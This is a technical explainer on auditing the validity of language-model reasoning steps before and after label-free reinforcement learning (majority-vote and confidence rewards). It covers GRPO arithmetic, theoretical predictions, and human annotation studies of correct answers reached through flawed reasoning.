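# Auditing the Validity of Reasoning Steps Before and After Label-Free Training

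## Label-free training and what it means for a step to be valid

Large language models solve mathematical and scientific problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before a final answer. Developers improve the results with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times, a formula scores each attempt, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. In known-answer training, which the literature calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. Since 2025, several research groups have used label-free training, which computes the score from the model's own outputs without a reference answer.

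Training with known answers and training without labels can both raise benchmark accuracy, but higher accuracy does not show that the reasoning steps have become sounder, because neither kind of reward depends on whether the steps are true. To find out, researchers have to check the steps in traces from before and after training. Most published audits of this kind cover known-answer training, and their results may not hold for models trained without labels.

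### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different reasoning steps and different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one.

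The label-free methods described below all use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question it samples a group of $G$ traces, gives each a reward $r_i$, and compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose five of eight traces receive a reward of 1 and three receive 0. The mean is 0.625, so the five have an advantage $A_i$ of about +0.77 and the three have about −1.29. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the five traces and lowers it for those in the other three, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If all eight traces receive the same reward, the question gives no signal.

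He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the result if the reward stays fixed and the update runs to its optimum. The optimal update multiplies the probability of every trace with reward 1 by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. The factor is the same for every rewarded trace, however good or bad its steps. With $\beta = 1$ (chosen here for easy arithmetic), rewarded traces that held 40% of the probability end with 64%. A real training step moves only part of the way to this optimum.

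### Three rewards that need no answers

The best-known label-free reward is a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sample $N$ traces for a question, extract the final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and take the most frequent one, $a^{*}$, as if it were the reference. The reward for trace $i$ is then

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & a_i = a^{*} \\ 0 & a_i \neq a^{*} \end{cases}$$

The term "majority-vote reward" is loose, since the winning answer may have well under half of the votes. In the main runs, the vote used 64 traces and the update used 32 of them. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. The model trained on those same 30 problems, without their answers.

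The survey of related work in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that many newer methods are still based on voting, with some softening the vote and others restricting which tokens the update may change. The weakness of voting is that it rewards a false answer if that answer is popular, and the answer's share of the vote then grows from round to round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to break this cycle by having external tools check the candidates. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that the vote reduces dozens of traces to one answer and discards every trace outside the majority, whatever its quality.

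Confidence rewards do without the vote. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, train with a method called INTUITOR, whose reward is self-certainty. It measures how far the model's next-token distribution $p$ lies from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ the same probability, and averages this over the $|o|$ tokens of the output $o$ that answers question $q$:

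$$\text{Self-certainty}(o|q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot|q,o_{<i})\big) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\mathcal{V}|}\log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\; p(j|q,o_{<i})\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use negative entropy instead, in a method called RENT. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few, so the reward for an output of $T$ tokens is

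$$r = -\frac{H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_T}{T}, \qquad H_t = \sum_{v} p_{t,v}\,\log\frac{1}{p_{t,v}}$$

Here $p_{t,v}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, and $H_t$ is the entropy at that position.

For example, if a model with a vocabulary of four tokens gives each token a probability of 25%, self-certainty is 0 and negative entropy is −1.39, their lowest possible values. If it gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, self-certainty rises to about 2.08 and negative entropy to −0.17.

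None of the three formulas has a term for whether a step is true. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an arithmetic slip with a grade-school problem in which Erica sees nine butterflies and one-third of them fly away. The trace gives one-third of nine as 4, which leaves 5. If 5 is the most common answer among the samples, the majority-vote reward gives this trace a 1 and a sound derivation of 6 a 0. A confidence reward scores the two equally if the model's token distributions were equally peaked in both. Known-answer training would reject this trace, but it would accept one that gives one-third of nine as 4 and then subtracts 4 from 9 to get 6.

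The case for confidence rewards rests on a correlation between a model's confidence and correct answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that this correlation was strongest near the end of a response and weak in the early tokens, which contain much of the derivation. They concede that a model can be "confidently wrong". Yet their claim that RENT teaches meaningful reasoning skills relies on accuracy and two sample traces, both sound, which are weak evidence about whether the reasoning steps are valid.

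### Four properties of a trace

Answer correctness concerns the last line only: does the final answer match the reference? In the butterfly problem the reference is 6.

A valid step is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps, but researchers use different standards to judge this. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) look for the first step that says something false about the question, the relevant science or an earlier part of the trace. They don't count dropping an approach or leaving out a proof as an error. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a study of known-answer training, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) require a trace to be logically accurate and complete. A trace that jumps straight to "6 are left" has no false step, but an auditor could fail it for incompleteness.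 This difference matters when comparing a model before and after training. Zhao and colleagues saw responses grow longer and more detailed under INTUITOR, and a model that only writes out more of its steps could improve on the second standard without its statements becoming more accurate.

Trace coherence is a weaker property than validity, because a coherent trace can still contain invalid steps. Samineni and colleagues, who also studied known-answer training, could not formally verify steps at scale, so they had the language model GPT-4o look for four kinds of error (false premises, false rules, miscalculations and wrong formatting). They counted a correct-answer trace as coherent if GPT-4o found none. How much weaker coherence is than validity depends on the detector. One that tests only arithmetic would pass "one-third of nine is 3, so 3 are left". GPT-4o classified errors with 57.8%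 accuracy on responses that humans had annotated, so traces counted as coherent may still contain errors it missed. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) uses "coherent" differently. It treats a step that comes after a gap as incoherent but still valid, because a reader could deduce the step from what came before.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer, whether or not that information is true. Their test is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. For example, one could replace "one-third of nine is 3" with "one-third of nine is 4" and let the model finish. If it still answers 6, the written step is weak evidence of how it reached that answer. A model can faithfully report a false step it relied on,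 or attach a valid derivation to an answer it has memorised. An audit of validity therefore shows whether the written argument holds, but not what computation took place inside the model.

In practice, a model can give correct answers without valid steps. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against treating traces as thought, discusses models trained to imitate the steps of A\*, a search algorithm whose traces a program can check exactly. Further reinforcement learning on outcomes improved the solutions without necessarily making the traces more valid. Accuracy rose even in models trained on irrelevant traces, while trace validity stayed very low. The rewards came from checking outcomes, so this is a finding about known-answer training.

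### Right and wrong answers, valid and invalid steps

An answer can be right or wrong and its steps valid or invalid, which gives four combinations. Yeadon and colleagues counted the cases in each. They took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and had three commercial models solve each one in numbered steps. Their counts describe finished models at a single point in time, so they do not measure the effect of any kind of training.

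| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

The 24 are flawed correct traces, which many papers call false positives. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before the conclusion. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip too small to change the answer. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of these, about a violin with a mute on its bridge, the model had to say whether a resonance frequency moves up or down. It argued about an amplitude instead and answered "down", which was right. *TRACE* (2026) adds other ways a trace can fall in or near this cell, such as recalling an answer from memory or matching keywords, though some of these leave out the argument without asserting anything false.

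The cell for sound traces with wrong answers is empty partly because the questions were carefully prepared. If the last step states the answer, a wrong answer is itself a false step, so a trace can only land in this cell when the answer key is at fault or the question has several acceptable answers. Yeadon and colleagues judged the key incorrect or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. They used corrected answers for 14 of the 79 questions they kept and removed ambiguous ones, including one on metal fatigue whose key was based on $10^7$ load cycles, although $10^6$ is equally standard. On an uncleaned benchmark, some sound traces would be marked wrong, and flawed traces that reproduce a bad key would be marked right.

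*TRACE* can give a high score to a response with a wrong answer, because it scores how well the reasoning is argued and not whether every claim is true. Its example is a chemistry answer by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that scored 0.86. The model correctly worked out that oxygen is a weaker oxidant in basic solutions, but then chose "weaker – faster" when the correct option was "weaker – slower". *TRACE* calls this a false positive, which is the reverse of the term's usual sense.

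### The basic audit

A before-and-after audit needs two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before and after training. Both answer the same questions with the same prompt, temperature and number of samples. Changing any of these also alters the mix of traces, and the auditor could not separate that change from the effect of training. The audit should also state whether the model trained on the questions it is answering, as it did in the TTRL experiments.

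The auditors should not know which checkpoint wrote a trace. It helps to withhold the reference answer too. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to flag traces with errors, once without the answer and once with it. With the answer, the models caught 30 percentage points more of the traces that ended wrongly. On flawed correct traces the change was −8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +3, so there is no sign that the answer helped them read the steps. They also became readier to accept traces whose answers matched. A trained checkpoint usually has more right answers, and auditors who hold the key may pass more of its traces for that reason alone. The safer order is to label the steps first and mark the answers afterwards. (The reference labels in that study came from people and models who did have the answer, and its authors acknowledge that this may have hidden subtle errors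 in correct-answer traces.)

Finally, the audit needs a control run that starts from the same checkpoint and trains on the same questions, but uses known answers as the reward. Without it, an auditor who finds sounder steps after label-free training cannot tell whether the label-free reward produced them or whether any reinforcement learning on those questions would have done so. He et al. ran both kinds of training on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and sampled 32 solutions per test problem from each run at temperature 0.6. The majority-vote run matched or beat the known-answer run on accuracy early on, but collapsed with longer training. They compared accuracy, reward and entropy, so an audit would still need to label the steps in both runs.

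### Three rates and two verdicts

Wen and colleagues supply the usual measures. For a question with $G$ traces, let $C$ be the number with a right answer and $D$ the number with a right answer and valid reasoning. The share of correct answers is $P(CA) = C/G$. The conditional validity rate is $P(CC|CA) = D/C$, the share of correct-answer traces that are also valid. The joint rate is $D/G$, the share of all traces that are right on both counts, and it equals the share of correct answers multiplied by the conditional rate. (Their measure CoT-Pass@K extends the joint rate to the chance that at least one of $K$ traces is right on both counts.)

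An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Each checkpoint writes 200 traces.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 80 | 120 |
| Right answer and valid steps | 60 | 84 |
| Share of correct answers | 40% | 60% |
| Conditional validity rate | 75% | 70% |
| Joint rate | 30% | 42% |

Training improved the joint rate, with the model now giving a sound solution to 42% of questions, up from 30%. But the conditional rate fell slightly, so a correct answer is now weaker evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. The number of traces that reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning rose from 20 to 36. Both rates are accurate, but an auditor who reports only one makes the training look either helpful or harmful by the choice of measure. The lower conditional rate also does not prove that the model's reasoning got worse, because the correct answers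 before and after training may come from different questions.

The averaging method can matter as much. Wen and colleagues compute each rate per question and then average over questions, whereas the table pools all traces. If one question has 50 correct traces, 45 of them valid, and another has 2 correct traces, neither of them valid, the pooled conditional rate is 87% and the per-question mean is 45%. The conditional rate is undefined for a question with no correct traces.

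Small samples can also mislead. If the 200 traces were independent, the five-point fall in the conditional rate would have a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be chance. The twelve-point rise in the joint rate would have a standard error of about 5 points. Both standard errors are probably too small, because traces on the same question share its difficulty. Yeadon and colleagues account for this by resampling whole questions, each with all its traces, when they compute their intervals.

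## What theory predicts about rewarding agreement and confidence

A reward computed without checking the steps can still change how many traces are valid, because valid steps and right answers tend to occur together. Wen and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about training with known answers. Replacing the known answer with a vote can reverse the theorem's conclusion on a single question. Researchers disagree about how much that matters when a model trains on many questions at once.

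### Why rewarding right answers can favour valid steps

For a given question, let $p$ be the share of the model's traces that are valid. A valid trace ends in the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and an invalid one with probability $\beta$. Wen and colleagues assume that $\alpha > \beta$, arguing that pre-training on huge amounts of text gives a model strong logical habits. They also assume that the group of sampled traces is large enough for stable averages and contains both right and wrong answers.

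If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the mean reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Putting these into the GRPO formula gives the expected advantages:

$$E[A \mid \text{valid}] = \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{invalid}] = \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

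Since $\alpha > \beta$, the expected advantage is positive for valid traces and negative for invalid ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes valid traces more common.

Suppose 20% of traces are valid, and that 90% of the valid traces and 10% of the invalid ones reach the right answer. Then $\mu$ is 0.26, and the expected advantages are about +1.46 for valid traces and −0.36 for invalid ones. (A valid trace can miss the right answer here because the theorem judges the reasoning separately from the final answer, which the model might miscopy.)

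These figures are averages. Every trace with the right answer receives +1.69, whether its steps are valid or not, and every other trace receives −0.59. In the example, 8% of all traces reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the update reinforces each of them as strongly as a valid one.

For this reason the theorem does not predict a rise in the conditional validity rate. That rate starts at 69% in the example, since 18% of all traces are both valid and right and 8% are flawed and right. Optimal updates scale all rewarded traces alike, so the ratio between these two groups stays the same, and so does the conditional rate, while the share of valid traces rises from 20% towards 69%. Wen and colleagues suggest that $\beta$ falls during training as spurious correlations weaken, but they do not derive this. In the simple model $\beta$ rises, because traces with right answers become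 a larger share of the flawed traces. One full update with a penalty strength of 1 takes it from 10% to 23%. The increase in the conditional rate that Wen and colleagues measured must come from something outside the theorem, such as learning that carries over between questions.

### Lucky answers and reliable shortcuts

A different model of training does predict that flawed reasoning disappears. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with an error-prone checker and groups the trained model's solutions into recurring ways of reasoning. The outcome depends on Youden's index, $J$, which is the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Incorrect ways of reasoning disappear if $J$ is positive and become dominant if it is negative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) observes that if developers want the reward to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through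 flawed steps counts as a false positive. $J$ is then $\alpha - \beta$, or 0.8 in the example, and the conditional validity rate should approach 100%.

The two predictions differ because they make different assumptions about flawed traces that reach the right answer. If a flawed way of reasoning has an independent one-in-ten chance of reaching the right answer on each attempt, training favors valid reasoning over it. But if a particular flawed trace always ends in the right answer, the reward does nothing to remove it.

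Training could favor a reliable shortcut over valid reasoning. Suppose the 8% all use one shortcut that always gives the right answer to this question. Its expected advantage is +1.69, compared with +1.46 for valid traces, which reach a wrong answer one time in ten. Wen and colleagues concede that training can reinforce biases that happen to produce right answers.

Experiments with imperfect external checkers give some idea of when this might happen, although they concern wrong outputs that a checker accepts rather than invalid steps behind right answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training with test suites that accept some wrong solutions did not amplify those solutions in three model families. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied checkers that wrongly rewarded a behaviour, such as using a certain word. The damage depended mainly on how common the behaviour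 was at the start and how well it matched the true reward. By analogy, a shortcut that is already common and usually gives the right answer would be the hardest to remove.

### Replacing the known answer with a vote

Wen and colleagues do not analyse votes, but one substitution in their formula extends their theorem to voting. This extension is an inference, not a published result. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the probabilities that a valid and an invalid trace, respectively, end in the most common answer. If that answer is right, the theorem applies unchanged. If it is wrong, $\alpha$ will usually be smaller than $\beta$, because valid reasoning seldom leads to a wrong answer. When $\alpha$ is smaller, the signs of both advantages flip.

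In the running example, suppose that many of the invalid traces make the same mistake:

| | True answer | Shared wrong answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid traces (20% of all) | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Invalid traces (80% of all) | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| All traces | 26% | 49% | 25% |

The wrong answer wins the vote by 49% to 26%. The two rewards then push in opposite directions:

| Expected advantage | Known-answer reward | Majority-vote reward |
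|---|---|---|
| Valid traces | +1.46 | −0.88 |
| Invalid traces | −0.36 | +0.22 |

Youden's index is now 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55, so *Rate or Fate?* would predict that invalid reasoning takes over. This result depends on the invalid traces sharing a wrong answer. If they were scattered over dozens of answers, the true answer could win the vote with its 26%, and voting would give the same rewards as the answer key.

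GRPO's scaling also makes each trace's advantage depend on how the vote splits. If a share $v$ of the traces gives the winning answer, each of them receives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$ and each of the others receives $-\sqrt{v/(1-v)}$. When the winning answer has 20% of the vote, these are +2.0 and −0.5. *What If Consensus Lies?* warns that a weak and wrong majority can therefore have an outsized influence, and proposes giving no positive reward unless the vote is clear. When the winning answer has 90%, the advantages are +0.33 and −3.0. *JURY-RL* (2026) focuses on strong majorities, where the penalty on each dissenting trace grows without limit as consensus strengthens. A rare valid trace on a question that the model confidently gets wrong would receive that penalty. However, dissenting traces also become rarer, and their combined penalty averaged over the group, $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, shrinks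 to zero as the vote approaches unanimity.

### Sharpening the starting model

Over many rounds, the vote has a cumulative effect. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on a single question a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely output towards 1, even if it is wrong. He and colleagues work out how fast this happens and which traces survive. They assume that the winning answer stays the same throughout and that every update increases its share. (Their proof needs slightly more, namely that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum.) The model then converges to

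$$\pi_\infty(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{P_0(a^{*} \mid x)} & \text{if trace } y \text{ ends in } a^{*} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $a^{*}$ is its most common answer to question $x$, and $P_0(a^{*} \mid x)$ is the total probability of the traces that end in it. The trained model is the starting model with all other traces deleted and the rest scaled up. He and colleagues call this sharpening, since training strengthens existing preferences and adds no new knowledge.

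In the worked example, with a penalty strength of 1 and updates that reach their optimum, the wrong answer's share rises from 49% to 72%, 88% and then 95% over three rounds. Valid traces fall from 20% of the total towards 2%, which is the proportion of wrong-answer traces that were valid at the start. If the true answer had won the vote, valid traces would have risen towards 69%, with no change in the conditional validity rate.

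The claim that the surviving traces keep their relative odds is the important one for an audit of steps, but it is also the least secure part of the theorem. It holds if every update reaches its optimum. For partial updates, the proof follows only the total share of the majority answer, not how that share divides among traces, so an ordinary training step could favour some traces over others. He and colleagues checked their assumptions by training separately on each of four problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The majority answer's share of the samples rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. They did not report whether the traces behind it had changed.

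Confidence rewards can give different scores to traces that reach the same answer. If the scores stay fixed, the factor in the optimal update becomes $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the trace's score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If two traces reach the same answer with average entropies of 0.3 and 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the update multiplies the odds of the more confident one relative to the other by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. The conditional validity rate could therefore rise if the model writes valid steps more confidently than flawed ones, or fall if it is most confident when making its habitual mistakes.

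He et al. argue that confidence rewards also sharpen the model, but they give only a proof sketch for most of these rewards. They treat self-certainty separately because even an improbable output can score highly on it.

### Why wrong votes may still help

The sharpening theorem assumes that the model stores a separate set of probabilities for each question. In practice, every update changes parameters that all questions share. Wilson, Huang and Huang argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) that this sharing makes wrong votes much less harmful than the theorem suggests.

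Their argument concerns gradients, the directions in which each question pushes the model's parameters. A training step sums the gradients from a batch of questions. In the models they measured, a question's gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's outputs on that question when the batch held 64 or more questions. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and the outcome depends on whether the errors from many wrong votes add up.

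To measure this, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts. One part points in the same direction as the known-answer update, though it may be shorter. The other part, misdirection, is at right angles to it. Let $R$ be the size of the misdirection relative to the known-answer update. For a batch of $B$ questions, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of which have a wrong majority,

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

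Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error and the known-answer gradient for a single question, while $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors and the gradients, respectively, align across questions. If the errors point in unrelated directions, $\rho_e$ is 0 and misdirection shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, no matter how many votes are wrong, but if they share a direction, some misdirection remains at any batch size.

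Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, scoring the same responses by majority vote and by reference answer. They compared the resulting updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two reference-answer updates from separate halves of the questions had a cosine of 0.842. The cosine was nearly the same, 0.834, between a majority-vote update from one half and a reference-answer update from the other. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between majority-vote and reference-answer updates was 1 within error on all five models.

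The structure of the errors mattered more than their number. When the researchers reversed 20% of the known-answer rewards at random, the corrected cosine stayed at 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29. INTUITOR's confidence reward is also biased, since it favours confident responses on every question. Its cosine was 0.97 on the same model after an adjustment for length, and between 0.76 and 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models. The argument therefore supports votes more strongly than confidence rewards.

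The evidence for votes is also limited. The main comparison leaves out questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong. If all are wrong, a known-answer reward gives no signal, but a vote can still promote one of the wrong answers. Including these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base left the corrected cosine close to 1 but raised misdirection within the batch from 0.43 to 0.75. Small differences also seem to build up during training. After 20 steps, that model's majority-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with known answers.

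*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) is much more pessimistic about shared parameters. According to its analysis, they combine with voting to drive the model towards giving the same answer to every question. Wilson and colleagues' criterion allows for this, because a preference for one answer across all questions is an error with a shared direction. They did not observe such a collapse, but their runs lasted only 26 steps. *Don't Peek at the Answer* proposes blocking the update on the answer tokens, so that only the reasoning tokens receive credit. That credit still depends on the vote, so the method does not distinguish valid from flawed reasoning.

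Wilson and colleagues did not examine reasoning steps in any of their tests. If the majority-vote update closely follows the known-answer update, it also reinforces flawed traces that end in the right answer. Their criterion suggests that flaws that differ from question to question might cancel out across a batch, but a general habit, such as guessing a rule from a few small cases, would not.

### What an audit of steps would find

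The theories make different predictions for the share of valid traces among all traces:

| | Questions with a right majority at the start | Questions with a wrong majority at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues (known answers) | Rises | Rises if some traces reach the right answer |
| Sharpening theorem (votes) | Rises if valid traces favour the right answer | Usually falls |
| Wilson and colleagues (votes) | Changes about as much as under known-answer training | Changes about as much as under known-answer training |

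The entries for votes are inferences, since neither He and colleagues nor Wilson and colleagues predict what happens to steps. The clearest disagreement is over questions the starting model usually gets wrong. On the question in the worked example, sharpening would cut the share of valid traces from 20% to about 2%. The batch argument implies that this share could rise instead, because other questions could outweigh the wrong vote. Wilson and colleagues estimated that, in the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority-vote update would make right answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions with a wrong majority.

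The conditional validity rate cannot settle this disagreement, because a question drops out of the average once it has no correct traces. Suppose an audit covers the example question, with a rate of 69%, and an easier one with a rate of 90%. If training removes every right answer to the first question and leaves the second unchanged, the average rises from about 80% to 90%, even though the model has lost nearly all its valid reasoning on the first. Auditors should therefore also report the share of valid traces among all traces, separately for questions whose majority answer was right before training and those whose majority answer was wrong.

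Audits should also separate the training questions from new ones. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, as in the TTRL experiments, so sharpening is most likely on the training questions. On new questions, even He and colleagues found that accuracy could improve after training on a small set with mostly wrong votes. Wilson and colleagues followed 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which had a correct majority answer at the start. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, 13 had a correct majority, almost three times the rate from resampling alone. Labelling the reasoning steps on those 13 problems before and after training would show whether the model had learned valid derivations or only better answers.

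## Human annotation of reasoning steps

The most direct way to check a reasoning step is to have someone who knows the subject read it. Large-scale human labelling of steps goes back to PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 judgements on individual steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. Lightman and colleagues released it in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step* and used it to train models that score steps. An audit of two checkpoints needs far fewer labels, but the annotators must apply their rule consistently enough that a difference of a few percentage points reflects the training rather than differences in labelling.

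The annotation studies described here examine finished models, commercial or open, and models trained on known answers. None compares a model before and after label-free training.

### The first-false-step rule

Yeadon and colleagues describe the annotation rules for their physics study in unusual detail. They prompted each model to put one logical operation in each numbered step and to box the final answer. Annotators then made two separate judgements about every trace.

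The annotators first decided whether the final answer was right. They accepted algebraically equivalent forms and numbers that matched the reference to the precision the problem warranted. An answer of 0.18 does not automatically match a reference of 0.175, because it may have been rounded too much.

They then recorded the number of the earliest step that asserted something false, or left the field empty if they found none. A wrong equation, number, physical law or assumption about the problem counts, and so does a false side remark that doesn't affect the result. A true but irrelevant remark does not count.

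In one boundary case from the instructions, a body is dropped from height $R$, but step 2 of the trace gives the height as $2R$ and the later steps use $2R$ consistently. Step 7 contains a separate mistake about a relative displacement, and this mistake determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2, because choosing step 7 would require annotators to judge what each error caused. Yeadon and colleagues consider that less reliable than judging whether a statement is false.

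Exploration needs its own rule because models often try an approach and then abandon it. If a model applies conservation of energy correctly and then abandons it, annotators don't mark an error, but they do mark an incorrect application, even if the model never uses the result. An error still counts if the model later corrects it. Annotators accept a plausible claim without proof, but if the model skips a derivation and then writes something false, they mark the false statement as an error.

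### How often annotators agree

Yeadon and colleagues tested their scheme in a pilot. The lead author annotated nine traces as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled 18 traces from six other questions. The table shows the share of annotator pairs whose labels matched.

| Judgement | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 0.930 |
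| Whether the trace contains an error | 0.859 |
| Which step is the first error, exactly | 0.434 |
| Which step is the first error, within one step | 0.643 |

Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement, and the team used this pilot to settle its rule on exploration. Agreement may therefore be higher under the final rules, but the team did not repeat the pilot.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that happens by chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Yeadon and colleagues do not report it, but if errors were as common in the pilot as in their final set (107 of 237 traces), an agreement of 0.859 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.72. Graduate students in *RFEval* (2026) reached a similar kappa, 0.700, on a different task, deciding whether a piece of model output contained a flaw. Their kappa was higher, 0.921, when they identified the output's stance.

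The pilot also asked annotators to rate each trace's coherence and name the type of error. They gave the same coherence rating in 92% of cases, and two error types covered 75% of the type labels. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both fields. These results suggest that an audit should count how many traces contain an error, because annotators can judge that fairly consistently. Labels for where the first error occurs are much less reliable, so they would only weakly support a claim that training pushed the first error later in the trace.

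In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces before resources ran out. Separately, two language models labelled all 237 through a structured debate. On the traces labelled by both, the physicists and the models agreed 79% of the time on whether there was an error. When both identified a step as wrong, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, though with some help from other language models.

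The author had to set the label for 16 of the 24 flawed correct traces, but for only 26 of the other 213. The flawed correct traces, which matter most to an audit of steps, were therefore the hardest to label, and most of their labels depend on one person's judgement.

*LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, had three annotators mark the first false step in each solution. By design, it contains roughly equal numbers of sound and flawed solutions, and it excludes any solution with a wrong answer in which annotators found no error. Both choices help when testing error detectors, but they mean the share of flawed solutions can't be used to estimate how often a model reasons badly. To estimate that, an audit needs a random sample of solutions from each checkpoint.

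### What was wrong with the 24 traces

Of the 154 physics traces with a right answer, 24 (16%) were flawed. All but two of these still had a valid argument for their answer.

One of the eight exploratory or repaired errors comes from a problem about quantum channels. The model claimed that a matrix had rank one, calculated several steps later that its rank was $d$, and then reached the correct bound.

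One of the seven errors in side claims misdescribed the phase of a wave passing through a slab of material, when the question asked only for the wave's amplitude. In one of the seven harmless slips, the model put the same wrong factor, equal to +1 or −1, into both halves of a product, so it squared to 1.

The two traces without a valid argument were the one about the violin and one about counting the values below 14 in a spectrum. The argument in the second trace relied on the false claim that the non-zero values come in identical pairs. The two relevant values are about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still correct because both are below 14.

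About one in six of the 154 traces contains something false, but only two reach their answer without a valid argument. Two cases are too few to estimate how common such failures are, and Yeadon and colleagues present them only as illustrations.

### Flawed correct traces in mathematics

Rates are higher in mathematics, partly because annotators have usually counted missing justification as a flaw. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model uses more computation on each question. In one approach, the model writes up to 256 solutions and a separate reward model helps choose among them. In another, the reward model guides a search one step at a time.

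They tested general-purpose Llama models and mathematics-specialised Qwen models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of 90 to 100 competition problems. Human annotators read the chosen solutions and marked one with a right answer as flawed if it contained any of four faults:

- a jump in reasoning, where the solution leaves out essential steps
- a logical error, such as an unjustified assumption
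- a calculation error
- a conceptual error, such as misreading a definition.

More samples generally raised accuracy both with and without the solutions that annotators judged flawed, but the gap between the two accuracy figures persisted. Harder benchmarks had higher rates of flawed solutions. On AIME problems, general-purpose models had higher rates than specialised ones, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which more often jumped to an answer or made logical errors.

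One of the selection methods, a vote weighted by the reward model's scores, resembles the majority-vote reward. This vote, too, selected flawed solutions. But it only chose among the outputs of a fixed model, so the result does not show what happens when a vote is used as a training reward.

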